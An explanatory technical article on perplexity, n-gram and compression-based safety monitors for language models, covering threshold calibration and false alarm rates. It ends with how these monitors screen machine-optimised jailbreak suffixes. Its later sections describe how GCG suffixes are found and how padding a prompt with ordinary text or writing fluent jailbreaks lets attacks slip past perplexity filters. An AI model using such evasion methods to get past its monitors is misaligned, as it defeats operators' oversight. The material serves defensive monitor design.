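# Perplexity filters, n-gram overlap and compression as safety monitors for large language models

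## What a cheap statistical monitor computes

A large language model is a program that takes some text and produces words that are likely to follow. Companies build chat assistants, search tools and coding agents on these models, and many also run a second program, called a monitor, to check the model's input and output. Some monitors are neural networks trained to recognise harmful content. A statistical monitor is a simpler kind that uses a fixed formula to compute a single number from a text, and raises an alarm when the number crosses a threshold. It is not trained on labelled examples of attacks.

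A statistical monitor usually computes one of three scores. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. N-gram overlap measures how many word sequences the text shares with a reference corpus. Compressed length measures how small a standard compressor, such as gzip, can make the text. Engineers and researchers use these scores to catch machine-optimised attack strings in prompts, find benchmark questions in training data, catch memorised text in outputs, and notice when the data reaching a system has changed.

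Each score measures how unusual a text is, or how much it repeats itself or another text. None of the formulas contains a term for harm, and these properties coincide with harm only some of the time. How often they do varies by task and has to be measured.

### Tokens and next-token probabilities

Language models process text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, or a single character. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, give the example of a sentence that opens "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". A good model gives "blue" or "clear" a fairly high probability as the next word and "refrigerator" a very low one.

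The probability of a whole text is the product of these values, each conditional on the tokens before it:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Multiplying the probabilities of many tokens soon gives a number too small for a computer to store accurately, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A long text always comes out less probable than a short one of the same kind, so programs divide the sum by the number of tokens to make texts of different lengths comparable.

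### Perplexity

The surprisal of a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave it. The unit is the bit. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the average:

perplexity = 2^( −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Using natural logarithms and powers of e gives the same perplexity. A model that assigns equal probability to k tokens at every step, and none to the rest, has a perplexity of k, so perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely options that would be just as hard to predict.

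If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their surprisals are 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits. The average is 1.5 bits, so the perplexity is 2^1.5, or about 2.83. If four more tokens follow, each with probability 1/4096, each adds 12 bits. The total rises from 6 bits to 54, the average over eight tokens is 6.75 bits, and the perplexity is about 108. Any threshold between 3 and 100 separates the two texts.

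The separation depends on how much ordinary text surrounds the strange part. If the same four unlikely tokens follow 96 ordinary ones that average 1.5 bits, the average for the whole text is only 1.92 bits and the perplexity is 3.8. Some monitors therefore use windowed perplexity, the highest perplexity found in any short stretch of the text.

Perplexity also depends on the model that computes it. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) scored the same megabyte of 2026 news articles with several sizes of Qwen3, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Greene reported bits per byte, the total surprisal in bits divided by the size of the raw text in bytes. The result was 0.80 for the version with 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 0.60 for the version with 14 billion.

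This dependence makes perplexity useful for a different purpose. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it as a common measure of AI developers' progress (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). That use compares different models' scores on the same text, whereas a monitor scores different texts with one model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objected that different tokenizers (programs that cut text into tokens) and different training data produce different scores. This also applies to monitors, so an operator who replaces the scoring model should expect to reset the threshold.

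### N-gram overlap

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, tokens or characters. If G(x) is the set of n-grams in a text x, and G(D) the set in a reference corpus D, the overlap is the share of the text's n-grams that also occur in the corpus:

overlap(x, D) = |G(x) ∩ G(D)| / |G(x)|

N-gram overlap detects copying well but paraphrase poorly, because changing one word removes up to n matches. Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "water boils at one hundred degrees", which has four 3-grams. An exact copy scores 4/4. If "near" replaces "at", three of the 3-grams change and only "one hundred degrees" still matches, so the score falls to 1/4.

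The choice of n matters because short n-grams often match by accident, while long ones rarely do. Many English texts share phrases such as "one of the". Jurafsky and Martin observe that even the entire web is too small to supply reliable counts for whole sentences, since people constantly write new ones. This makes it hard to estimate probabilities by counting, but it is useful for a monitor. Because most long word sequences have never occurred before, a long match suggests that one text was the source of the other, or that both drew on a third. The exceptions are set phrases, legal boilerplate and famous quotations.

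Counts of n-grams can also yield probabilities. The number of times a corpus contains "boils at", divided by the number of times it contains "boils", estimates the probability of "at" after "boils". A program that estimates every word's probability this way is a small language model, and it can also compute perplexity. This was the usual way to model language before neural networks.

### Compressed length, and why the scores are related

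The compressed length C(x) is the size in bytes of a text x after lossless compression, which allows the original to be recovered exactly. Dividing C(x) by the original size gives the compression ratio. Gzip and the closely related zlib work mainly by replacing repeated strings with short references to earlier copies (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026, *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*). Gzip usually searches the previous 32 kilobytes for these copies. Repetitive text shrinks a great deal, ordinary prose shrinks to a third or a half of its size, and random bytes do not shrink at all.

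Compression and probability are two descriptions of one quantity. An ideal code uses about −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p, so common events get short codes and rare events get long ones. Shannon's source coding theorem states that no code can do better on average. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, describe arithmetic coding, the procedure that comes closest to this limit in practice:

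1. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one piece for each possible token, with widths in proportion to the model's probabilities.
2. It keeps the piece that belongs to the token that actually occurs, and divides that piece in the same way for the next token.
3. At the end of the text it writes down the shortest binary number that identifies the final interval.

In the four-token example above, the final interval has a width of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/4, or 1/64. Identifying an interval of that width takes 6 bits, give or take one or two, and the four surprisals also sum to 6 bits. The total surprisal of a text is therefore approximately its compressed length under the language model.

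The conversion works in the other direction too. If a compressor encodes a text in ℓ bits, we can treat 2^−ℓ as the text's probability, and the extra bits needed for one more symbol give a probability for that symbol. Delétang and colleagues used gzip in this way to generate data. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) proves a formal version of the equivalence. Any next-token predictor can be converted into an order-preserving compressor, whose outputs sort in the same order as its inputs, and any such compressor can be converted into a predictor. The error changes by at most 2. The order-preserving condition is necessary if and only if there exist one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert.

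Gzip is a crude language model in this sense. On Wikipedia text in pieces of 2,048 bytes, Delétang and colleagues found that gzip reduced the data to 48.1% of its size, while Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, reduced it to 8.9%, not counting the size of the model itself. Most of the difference reflects knowledge of English. Jurafsky and Martin contrast a normal sentence about three guys standing on the sidewalk with the same twelve words in scrambled order. A language model gives the normal sentence a much higher probability, but gzip should compress both to nearly the same length because neither contains much repetition. Compressed length is therefore mostly a measure of repetition and a weak measure of strangeness. Researchers who study memorisation use this when they divide a text's surprisal by its zlib-compressed length, so that merely repetitive text does not look memorised.

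### Normalized compression distance and short strings

Compressors can also compare two texts. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi, in *Clustering by Compression*, start from the idea that two objects are similar if one of them helps to compress the other. Their normalized compression distance (NCD) compares the compressed length of the two texts joined together, C(xy), with their separate lengths:

NCD(x, y) = ( C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)} ) / max{C(x), C(y)}

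The distance ranges from near 0, when the second text adds almost nothing new, to near 1, when the texts share almost nothing. In an example from Hurwitz and colleagues, "ababa" and "babab" compress to 4 bytes each and to 5 bytes together, a distance of (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25. The sequence "abcefg" compresses to 5 bytes alone and to 8 bytes together with "ababa", a distance of (8 − 4)/5 = 0.80. The division matters because the same absolute difference can be large or trivial. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi note that two genomes with 9,000 differences are very different if they are 18,000 bases long, but nearly identical if they are three billion bases long.

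These small numbers are for a compressor with no fixed overhead, but real compressors have some. *GZIP File Format Specification* (Deutsch, 1996) defines a format that puts a ten-byte header before any data. If two unrelated texts each compress to c bytes plus a header of h bytes, each has a compressed length of h + c and the two together have h + 2c. The distance between them is then c/(h + c), when it should be 1. With a ten-byte header, texts of 1,000 compressed bytes score 0.99, which is close enough. Texts of 20 compressed bytes score 0.67, and texts of ten score 0.5, so two unrelated strings appear half alike. Lengths also come in whole bytes, so a short string has few possible scores.

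Gzip compresses short texts less well even when its header adds almost nothing to the total. Delétang and colleagues counted the header only once for a whole dataset, because it can be larger than the compressed data. Gzip's output still grew from 32.3% of the original size on an undivided gigabyte of Wikipedia to 48.1% on pieces of 2,048 bytes, since each piece began with no earlier text to refer back to. Many chat prompts are shorter than 2,048 bytes. Very long texts can also distort the normalized compression distance. Cebrián Ramos, Alfonseca and Ortega de la Puente studied gzip, bzip2 and PPMZ and found that the distance can differ from zero even between an object and itself when the objects do not fit in the compressor's window.

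### The four jobs and their adversaries

| Job | What counts as harmful | Who may work against the monitor | Usual sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening prompts | A string, found by automated search, that makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse | The writer of the prompt | High perplexity |
| Searching training data | Benchmark questions or answers, exact or reworded, that inflate a test score | A developer who gains from a high score | High n-gram overlap with the benchmark |
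| Checking outputs | Passages of private or copyrighted text that the model reproduces from its training data | A user who tries to extract the text | High n-gram overlap with the protected text |
| Watching for change | Data unlike the data on which engineers built or calibrated the system | Nobody | A lasting movement in any of the scores |

The adversaries differ in what they control. A prompt writer composes the text that the monitor scores, and can often submit another version after a refusal. A static attacker does not adjust to the monitor, while an adaptive attacker knows how it works, or can probe it, and changes the attack accordingly. Results against static attackers are therefore weak evidence of how a monitor will perform against adaptive ones.

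A developer who trains on benchmark questions (researchers call this contamination) is in a stronger position, because they choose the training data and are often the only party able to search it. Much contamination is still accidental, since benchmark questions circulate on the web. A user who tries to extract memorised text controls the prompt but influences the output only indirectly. Distribution shift, a change in the kind of data a system receives, is normally unintentional. It may follow from a new product, a new group of customers or a new language among them, and it is hard to tell which changes matter.

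Whether high or low perplexity is a warning sign also depends on the concern. High perplexity in a prompt is suspicious because search procedures tend to produce strings that no person would write. Low perplexity is a warning sign of memorisation, since a model assigns high probability to text it has stored.

Harmless text can be very unusual. Greene also scored *Finnegans Wake*, James Joyce's last novel, written in a largely invented idiom. The smallest Qwen3 model needed 2.11 bits per byte for it, against 0.80 for news, and gzip needed 3.68 against 3.02. A filter with its threshold between 0.80 and 2.11 would block the novel. Missing harmful text is a more serious problem. A dangerous request in plain English has low perplexity, and so may a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker places in a web page or document so that a model will follow it instead of the user's instructions.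 Moving the threshold changes how many harmless texts the monitor flags and how many harmful ones it misses, but it cannot fix either problem.

### Between a formula and a neural classifier

One way to bring harm into the calculation is to learn it from examples. A linear n-gram classifier does this at little cost. It counts the n-grams in a text, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds up the results:

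score(x) = b + Σ w(g) × f(g, x)

Here f(g, x) is the count of n-gram g in the text, usually adjusted so that rare n-grams count for more, and b is a constant. A training procedure such as logistic regression sets the weights from texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The classifier can then give a large weight to a phrase typical of attacks even if the phrase is ordinary English, which no perplexity filter can do. It still has no representation of meaning beyond the n-grams it counts. Learned classifiers, which are neural models trained or prompted to label text, come next in complexity and usually in compute.

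A monitor that learns from labelled examples is a trained classifier rather than a statistical score, even if it is built on a compressor. Hurwitz and colleagues join together all the training texts of each class, measure how many extra bytes a new text adds to each collection, and assign the text to the class where it adds the fewest. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the best compression method reached an accuracy of 0.906 with the full training set. The best of three conventional baselines (two linear n-gram classifiers and a nearest-neighbour method on the same features) reached 0.927. On Android malware, compression did better, with 0.936 against 0.852 for the baseline. Sorting news by topic is much easier than detecting attacks, and no one was trying to mislead the classifier. Still, the news result suggests that anyone with labelled text should try a linear n-gram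 classifier before a compressor.

Hurwitz and colleagues warn that large language models compress text far better than gzip but give unpredictable results as the compressor in NCD-based classification, so measuring likelihood more accurately does not necessarily improve detection.

### What the scores cost to compute

Compression takes very little compute. On one thread of a laptop processor, the best compression methods in Hurwitz and colleagues' news experiments took between 0.08 and 1.22 milliseconds per query. Large files take longer, and the slowest malware setting took 282 milliseconds. Computing NCD against every item in a large collection multiplies the computation by the number of items.

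Most of the work in n-gram overlap comes at the start, when an engineer builds an index of the corpus. Jurafsky and Martin cite the infini-gram project, which uses an index called a suffix array to look up n-grams of any length in 5 trillion tokens. A suffix array lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so a search can halve the list at each step and needs about 42 steps for 5 trillion entries. Storage is the main constraint at that scale, but the index for a benchmark of a few thousand questions fits easily in memory.

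Perplexity is the most computationally demanding of the three because it requires a language model. A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Scoring a 500-token prompt with a 600-million-parameter model takes about 600 billion operations, or roughly six milliseconds on a processor that sustains 100 trillion per second. The model's weights occupy about 600 megabytes at one byte per parameter. A neural classifier of the same size needs about as much computation for the same prompt, so a perplexity filter saves more on labelled data and training than on hardware. If the operator can read probabilities directly from the model that is already processing the text, the score requires almost no extra computation.

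## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

Developers usually choose a monitor's threshold by deciding how many false alarms are acceptable, then finding the score that produces that many on harmless traffic. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the monitor flags, and the detection rate is the share of harmful texts that it flags. Both depend on the threshold, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

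### Calibration on harmless traffic

1. The operator collects harmless texts like those the monitor will receive in use, and has people read a sample to check for attacks.
2. The monitor scores each text as it would in use, with the same scoring model, window length and treatment of long inputs.
3. The operator picks a target false positive rate, α, and sets the threshold at the 1 − α quantile of the scores. For a target of 1%, this is the value that 1% of the scores exceed.
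4. The operator freezes the threshold and measures the false positive rate on other harmless texts, preferably from a later period.
5. The operator repeats the measurement separately for code, mathematics, each common language, very short prompts and any other type of traffic that might score differently.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the third step as a formula, in which C is the set of calibration texts, s(x) is the score of text x, and Q is the quantile:

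τ = Q₁₋α({ s(x) : x ∈ C })

The monitor raises an alarm when s(x) > τ.

Small calibration sets need a correction. With 999 harmless texts and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold should be the tenth-highest score. A new harmless text from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten and triggering an alarm. With fewer than 99 texts, even the highest score is too low a threshold to guarantee a 1% rate.

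This guarantee holds only on average over many possible calibration sets, and an operator has just one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how the true false-alarm rate varies between sets. It follows a Beta distribution with a relative spread of roughly 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration texts and α is the target rate. With 1,600 texts and a target of 1%, about 16 scores lie above the threshold and the relative spread is 25%. The chance that the true rate exceeds 1.5% is then about 3%. Reducing the spread to 10% takes about 10,000 texts for a 1% target and 100,000 for a 0.1% target. Operators who want more assurance can apply a stricter correction, such as the one in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which has a setting that makes the guarantee hold for at least 90% of calibration sets. This raises the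 threshold, so the monitor misses some texts it would otherwise have detected.

The fourth step is necessary because a threshold nearly always looks good on the data used to set it. *SearchInject* (2026) tests a filter for manipulated search results with a false alarm limit of 0.5%. The chosen threshold gave 0.498% on the calibration data, but the paper warns that this does not guarantee 0.5% on new samples. Published evaluations often skip this step. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports detection at a 1% false positive rate with thresholds set on the same harmless texts used for the evaluation, and notes that this favours the detectors.

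### When the traffic differs from the calibration set

Curated prompts are easy to obtain but represent real traffic poorly. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied them to two collections of real users' prompts. They tested five detectors on each of four language models. On one collection, 19 of the 20 detector-model pairs had a false positive rate above 5%. Windowed perplexity flagged between 12% and 17% of harmless prompts across the two collections.

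The small calibration set does not explain the false alarm rates. The researchers estimate that chance could account for rates up to about 9%, and for the one detector they checked, an equally small calibration set of real prompts produced fewer false alarms. Removing prompts with obvious signs of an attack made little difference. When they recalibrated on real prompts, windowed perplexity's average detection rate on Llama 2 fell from 34% to 25%, so part of the original rate had come from flagging too many prompts of every kind.

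Even an accurate overall false positive rate can hide a type of text that the monitor handles badly. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a linear n-gram classifier on harmless text from four specialised fields. It flagged 25% of the legal passages but no more than 1.2% of the medical, financial or programming ones. If legal text makes up 1% of a service's traffic, that error rate adds only a quarter of a percentage point to the overall figure.

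A perplexity filter is likely to raise more false alarms on some types of text than on others. A scoring model that has seen little Welsh or little mathematical notation gives high perplexity to ordinary examples of either. Very short prompts are also likely to cause false alarms, because an average over five tokens varies much more than an average over 500, so more of the scores are extreme. Where false-alarm rates differ widely between types, the operator can set a separate threshold for each type, provided there is enough harmless text of that type to calibrate on.

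### What a 1% false positive rate means in practice

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, 100 of them attacks, and its monitor has a 1% false positive rate and a 70% detection rate. The monitor flags 70 of the attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, or about 10,000, so only about 0.7% of its alarms are real.

The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If π is the share of prompts that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then:

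precision = πd / ( πd + (1 − π)f )

When attacks are rare, precision depends far more on f than on d. Perfect detection would raise the number of true alarms in the example from 70 to 100, but precision would still be 1%. Reducing the false positive rate raises precision much more, as the next table shows. The table holds detection at 70%, which is generous because a higher threshold normally catches fewer attacks.

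| False positive rate | False alarms per day | True alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 70 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 70 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 70 | 41% |

Axelsson (1999) made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluding that the false alarm rate is what limits systems that look for break-ins on computer networks. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, apply the same reasoning to prompt injection and evaluate detectors at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, their own trained detector caught 65.3% of attacks, and PromptGuard, a prominent earlier detector, caught 9.4%.

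The acceptable false alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system refuses the prompt, ten thousand false alarms a day is a serious nuisance for users. If a person instead spends two minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take more than 330 hours a day. If an alarm only sends the prompt to a second, more accurate automatic check, a 1% rate may be acceptable.

### Repeated tests and clean test runs

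With windowed perplexity, every stretch of text that the monitor scores is another chance for a false alarm. If a prompt has 50 independent windows and each has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If an operator calibrates on single windows for a 0.1% false alarm rate and each prompt has 50 independent windows, nearly 5% of benign prompts will raise an alarm, almost 50 times the rate the operator expected. Real windows often overlap and come from the same text, so they are not independent and the true rate is usually lower. It cannot exceed 50 × 0.1%, or 5%, however the windows are related.

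The operator can fix this by calibrating on the quantity that triggers the alarm, which is the highest window score in each prompt. The threshold is then a quantile of those maxima over a set of harmless prompts. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does the equivalent for monitors that check a model's output step by step. It counts a false alarm whenever any step of a safe output crosses the threshold, and calibrates a single threshold on that rate. Calibration controls false alarms, but it cannot make a weak score better at separating safe outputs from unsafe ones. In the paper's tests on mathematical reasoning, a monitor that used the model's own token probabilities caught about half of the incorrect solutions at a false alarm rate near 30%, while a model trained to check each step caught more than 90%.

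Longer texts contain more windows, so a threshold that works for short prompts can cause many false alarms on long ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found this with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. They chose thresholds on short prompts and tested the probes on harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Three probes that relied on the maximum over the text had false positive rates between 1% and 2% on short prompts, and 14%, 44% and 82% on the long ones. A probe that averaged over the whole text avoided the false alarms but missed 99% of the long attacks. The team selected a probe that takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts and missed 3% of the long attacks. Perplexity filters that take a maximum over windows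 have the same problem.

Another common error is to read too much into a test with no false alarms. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. So 1,000 trials without a false alarm show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.3%. For n trials, the limit is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

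At a million prompts a day, a false positive rate of 0.3% means 3,000 false alarms a day. For half of the alarms in the earlier example to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.007%. Showing that the monitor achieves this would take roughly 43,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. The prompts would also have to be independent, because a thousand prompts from the same 20 users give much weaker evidence than a thousand from different people.

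### ROC area, F1 and detection at a fixed false positive rate

Researchers often summarise a detector by the area under its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, which does not depend on a single threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

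A monitor can have a high AUC and still be useless. Suppose every harmful text scores higher than 95% of harmless texts but lower than the other 5%. The AUC is 0.95, yet any threshold with a false positive rate below 5% detects none of the harmful texts.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) studied membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. A simple method, which guesses that items with low error were in the training data, was right 60% of the time on an image classifier when half the items were members. But it identified no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and it did no better than chance at any rate below 20%. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) does not show this failure because it gives equal weight to every false positive rate, including those above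 50%, where nobody would run a detector. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the detection rate at a fixed low false positive rate and plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes so that readers can see the low end.

Attack detectors can also have a high AUC but miss most attacks when the threshold is set for few false positives. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that uses a model's internal representations, on a family of attacks that append a suffix to the prompt. On Llama 3, its AUC was 0.918, but it caught only 0.2% of the attacks at a threshold set for 5% false positives. On Llama 2, it caught 11% of them at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

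AUC can also undervalue a detector. On Llama 2, windowed perplexity had an average AUC of 0.574 over twelve attack families, against 0.935 for MTK. But with thresholds set for 1% false positives, windowed perplexity caught more attacks on average, 17.1% against 12.5%. It caught every attack in the suffix family and relatively few of the others, which is a good reason to report each family separately. The 1% figures are rough, since only about ten calibration prompts lay above each threshold.

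F1 has a different weakness. It combines precision with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection / (precision + detection)

F1 depends on how common attacks are, because precision does. A monitor with 70% detection and 1% false positives has an F1 of 0.82 on a test set that is half attacks. On the million prompts described earlier, the same monitor at the same threshold has an F1 of 0.014. The best detector that Shire and Kim trained had an F1 of 0.988 and an AUC of 0.998 on ordinary test data, but it flagged 31% of the harmless prompts about security and related topics that they drew from public collections. Its precision fell from 0.893 with nine harmless prompts per attack to 0.070 with 999.

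Specialists disagree about whether to report precision. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and related measures because they show the effect of attacks being rare. Carlini and colleagues prefer detection and false positive rates because these do not depend on how common the target is, which is often unknown. These rates are more useful in a published result, since readers can combine them with their own base rate to calculate precision. An operator who knows roughly how many attacks to expect should calculate precision as well as the two rates.

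### How a threshold goes stale

A threshold gives the intended false positive rate only on traffic like the calibration set. A new product feature, a new group of customers, a longer standard prompt or a different scoring model can shift the scores of harmless texts, which changes the false positive rate if the threshold stays the same.

When attacks are rare, an operator can see this without labelling anything, because nearly all alarms are false and the alarm rate is almost equal to the false positive rate. In the example of a million prompts, the alarm rate is 1.007%. If it rises to 3%, either the false positive rate has roughly tripled or attacks have risen from 100 a day to nearly 30,000. Reading a few dozen of the new alarms should show which of these happened.

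With 10,000 alarms a day, the operator can also detect small changes in the alarm rate. Chance alone would move the daily count by about 100 in either direction, so a lasting change from 1.00% to 1.04% deserves attention once the operator has allowed for ordinary differences between weekdays and weekends. A falling rate also matters, because it often means that scores for harmless inputs have dropped and the threshold is now higher than it needs to be. The monitor then misses attacks that it could catch at the original false positive rate.

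The overall alarm rate can stay level while the rate for code rises and the rate for English prose falls, so operators should track each type separately. Formal tests for distribution shift can also detect changes in the scores that don't affect the alarm rate. Operators can correct for these shifts by repeating the calibration on recent traffic, including the check for attacks. If a new attack has become common and stays in the calibration set, its high scores raise the threshold, and the monitor lets more of it through.

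## Screening prompts for machine-optimised suffixes

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model comply anyway. People write some jailbreaks by hand, such as by asking the model to play a character who has no rules. Automated search can also find jailbreaks, usually in the form of an adversarial suffix, a string that follows the harmful request and makes the model answer it. In 2023 researchers proposed perplexity filters as a defence against these suffixes, and most of the evidence about the filters still comes from this use.

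### Why automated search produces gibberish

The best-known search method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It starts from a placeholder, such as a row of exclamation marks, and repeatedly tries replacing single tokens. It keeps the replacements that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request.

This procedure does not reward readable text, and readable strings are a tiny share of all possible strings. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. If ordinary English has a perplexity of 30, only about 30²⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) of them resemble it. The search therefore nearly always ends in a jumble of word fragments, punctuation, and scraps of code or foreign words.

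Language models assign very low probability to such jumbles. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a model's probabilities average 1/32,000, so a token picked at random has an average surprisal of at least about 15 bits. English with a perplexity of 30 averages about 5 bits per token. GCG does not pick tokens at random, so its strings can be somewhat less surprising than random ones, but they are still much more surprising than English. The scoring model can differ from the model under attack, because any model that has learned from ordinary text assigns low probability to gibberish.

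### The first measurements

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, ran GCG against Vicuna, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. They produced 1,407 attack prompts from 67 harmful requests and measured the prompts' perplexity with GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and every genuine attack scored above 200. Some prompts still ended in the row of exclamation marks that GCG starts from. These scored below 18, because repetition is easy to predict, but they did not work as attacks.

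The researchers also scored about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven datasets. Most ordinary English had low perplexity, but some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases. Foreign words, mathematics, code, misspellings and odd symbols also raised the score. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise warns that code, web addresses and mathematics could cause false alarms. GPT-2 could not score one-word prompts such as "Hi" and "Continue" because it had no earlier token from which to predict them, so an operator needs a separate rule for these prompts.

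Alon and Kamfonas reduced the false alarms by also using prompt length. Many of the harmless prompts with extreme scores were very short, whereas an attack contains a full request and a long suffix. They used LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, to train a classifier on two inputs, perplexity and the number of tokens. The classifier can learn, for example, to ignore high perplexity in a five-token prompt.

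They compared it with plain thresholds using F2, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to detection than to precision:

F2 = 5 × precision × detection / (4 × precision + detection)

| Method | F2, all attacks | F2, GCG attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| LightGBM on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The F2 scores also limit the possible number of false alarms. With 359 GCG attacks and about 26,000 harmless prompts in the test data, the threshold of 1,000 can have caused at most about 165 false alarms (0.6%), and LightGBM at most about 16 (0.06%). Even a rate of 0.6% would mean nearly half as many false alarms as attacks in this test data, and attacks are usually much rarer in real traffic.

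The LightGBM result is probably optimistic. The classifier's harmless test prompts came from the same seven datasets as its training prompts, so it had already learned what length and perplexity are normal for those datasets. Other kinds of traffic could cause many more false alarms.

### Hand-written jailbreaks

LightGBM detected 355 of the 359 GCG attacks but none of the 23 hand-written jailbreaks in the test data. Hand-written jailbreaks consist of ordinary sentences, so their perplexity falls in the same range as that of harmless prompts.

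Later tests on fluent jailbreaks gave mixed or worse results. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports AUCs from 0.43 to 0.96 for perplexity on eight hand-written templates. An AUC below 0.5 means the jailbreak usually had lower perplexity than a harmless prompt. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on jailbreaks that rely on meaning and are fluent by design. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 test records at any of five thresholds, although 346 were successful jailbreaks. The paper attributes this to using the filter on the wrong kind of attack, since the filter's designers had said it fails on prompts written by people.

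Perplexity filtering relies on attacks being less probable than ordinary text, which isn't true of attacks written in plain English. If most attackers write that way, a filter may catch nearly all GCG suffixes and still stop few attacks overall.

### How a long prompt hides a short suffix

Even a gibberish suffix can escape a filter that scores the whole prompt, because perplexity is based on an average. If a request has r tokens and the suffix has s, the average surprisal of the prompt is:

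H = (r × H_request + s × H_suffix) / (r + s)

The perplexity is then 2^H. As r grows, the suffix contributes less and less to the result.

In the earlier example, adding four 12-bit tokens to 96 ordinary ones raised the perplexity of the whole text only from 2.8 to 3.8, and many harmless prompts would score higher than that. But a four-token window that contains only the strange tokens has a perplexity of 2¹², or 4,096. Longer windows that contain all four fall between these values:

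| Tokens scored together | Average surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 bits | 4,096 |
| 10 | 5.7 bits | 52 |
| 20 | 3.6 bits | 12 |
| 100 (whole prompt) | 1.92 bits | 3.8 |

Ordinary text also dilutes the effect of a realistically long suffix on a prompt's perplexity. Suppose a 20-token suffix averages 12 bits per token and the rest of the prompt averages 5. With a 15-token request, the whole prompt has a perplexity of 512. If the user also pastes in a 1,000-token document, the perplexity falls to about 35, compared with 32 without the suffix. Alon and Kamfonas found very high scores partly because their attack prompts contained only a short request and the suffix.

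Short windows reduce this dilution but are more sensitive to harmless oddities, which can include names, abbreviations and typing errors. If one token has a surprisal of 12 bits and the others have 1.5 bits each, the perplexity is 17 in a four-token window but only 6 in a ten-token window. A filter with short windows therefore needs a higher threshold.

The position of the windows also affects detection. If the filter cuts the prompt into separate four-token blocks, a boundary may split the suffix across two blocks, each with two strange tokens and two ordinary ones. Each block then has a perplexity of 108, whereas a block aligned with the suffix would have 4,096. Moving the window forward one token at a time avoids this problem and requires almost no extra computation, because the model has already produced the token probabilities. However, the operator must calibrate the threshold with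 the same overlapping windows.

### Whole-prompt and windowed filters compared

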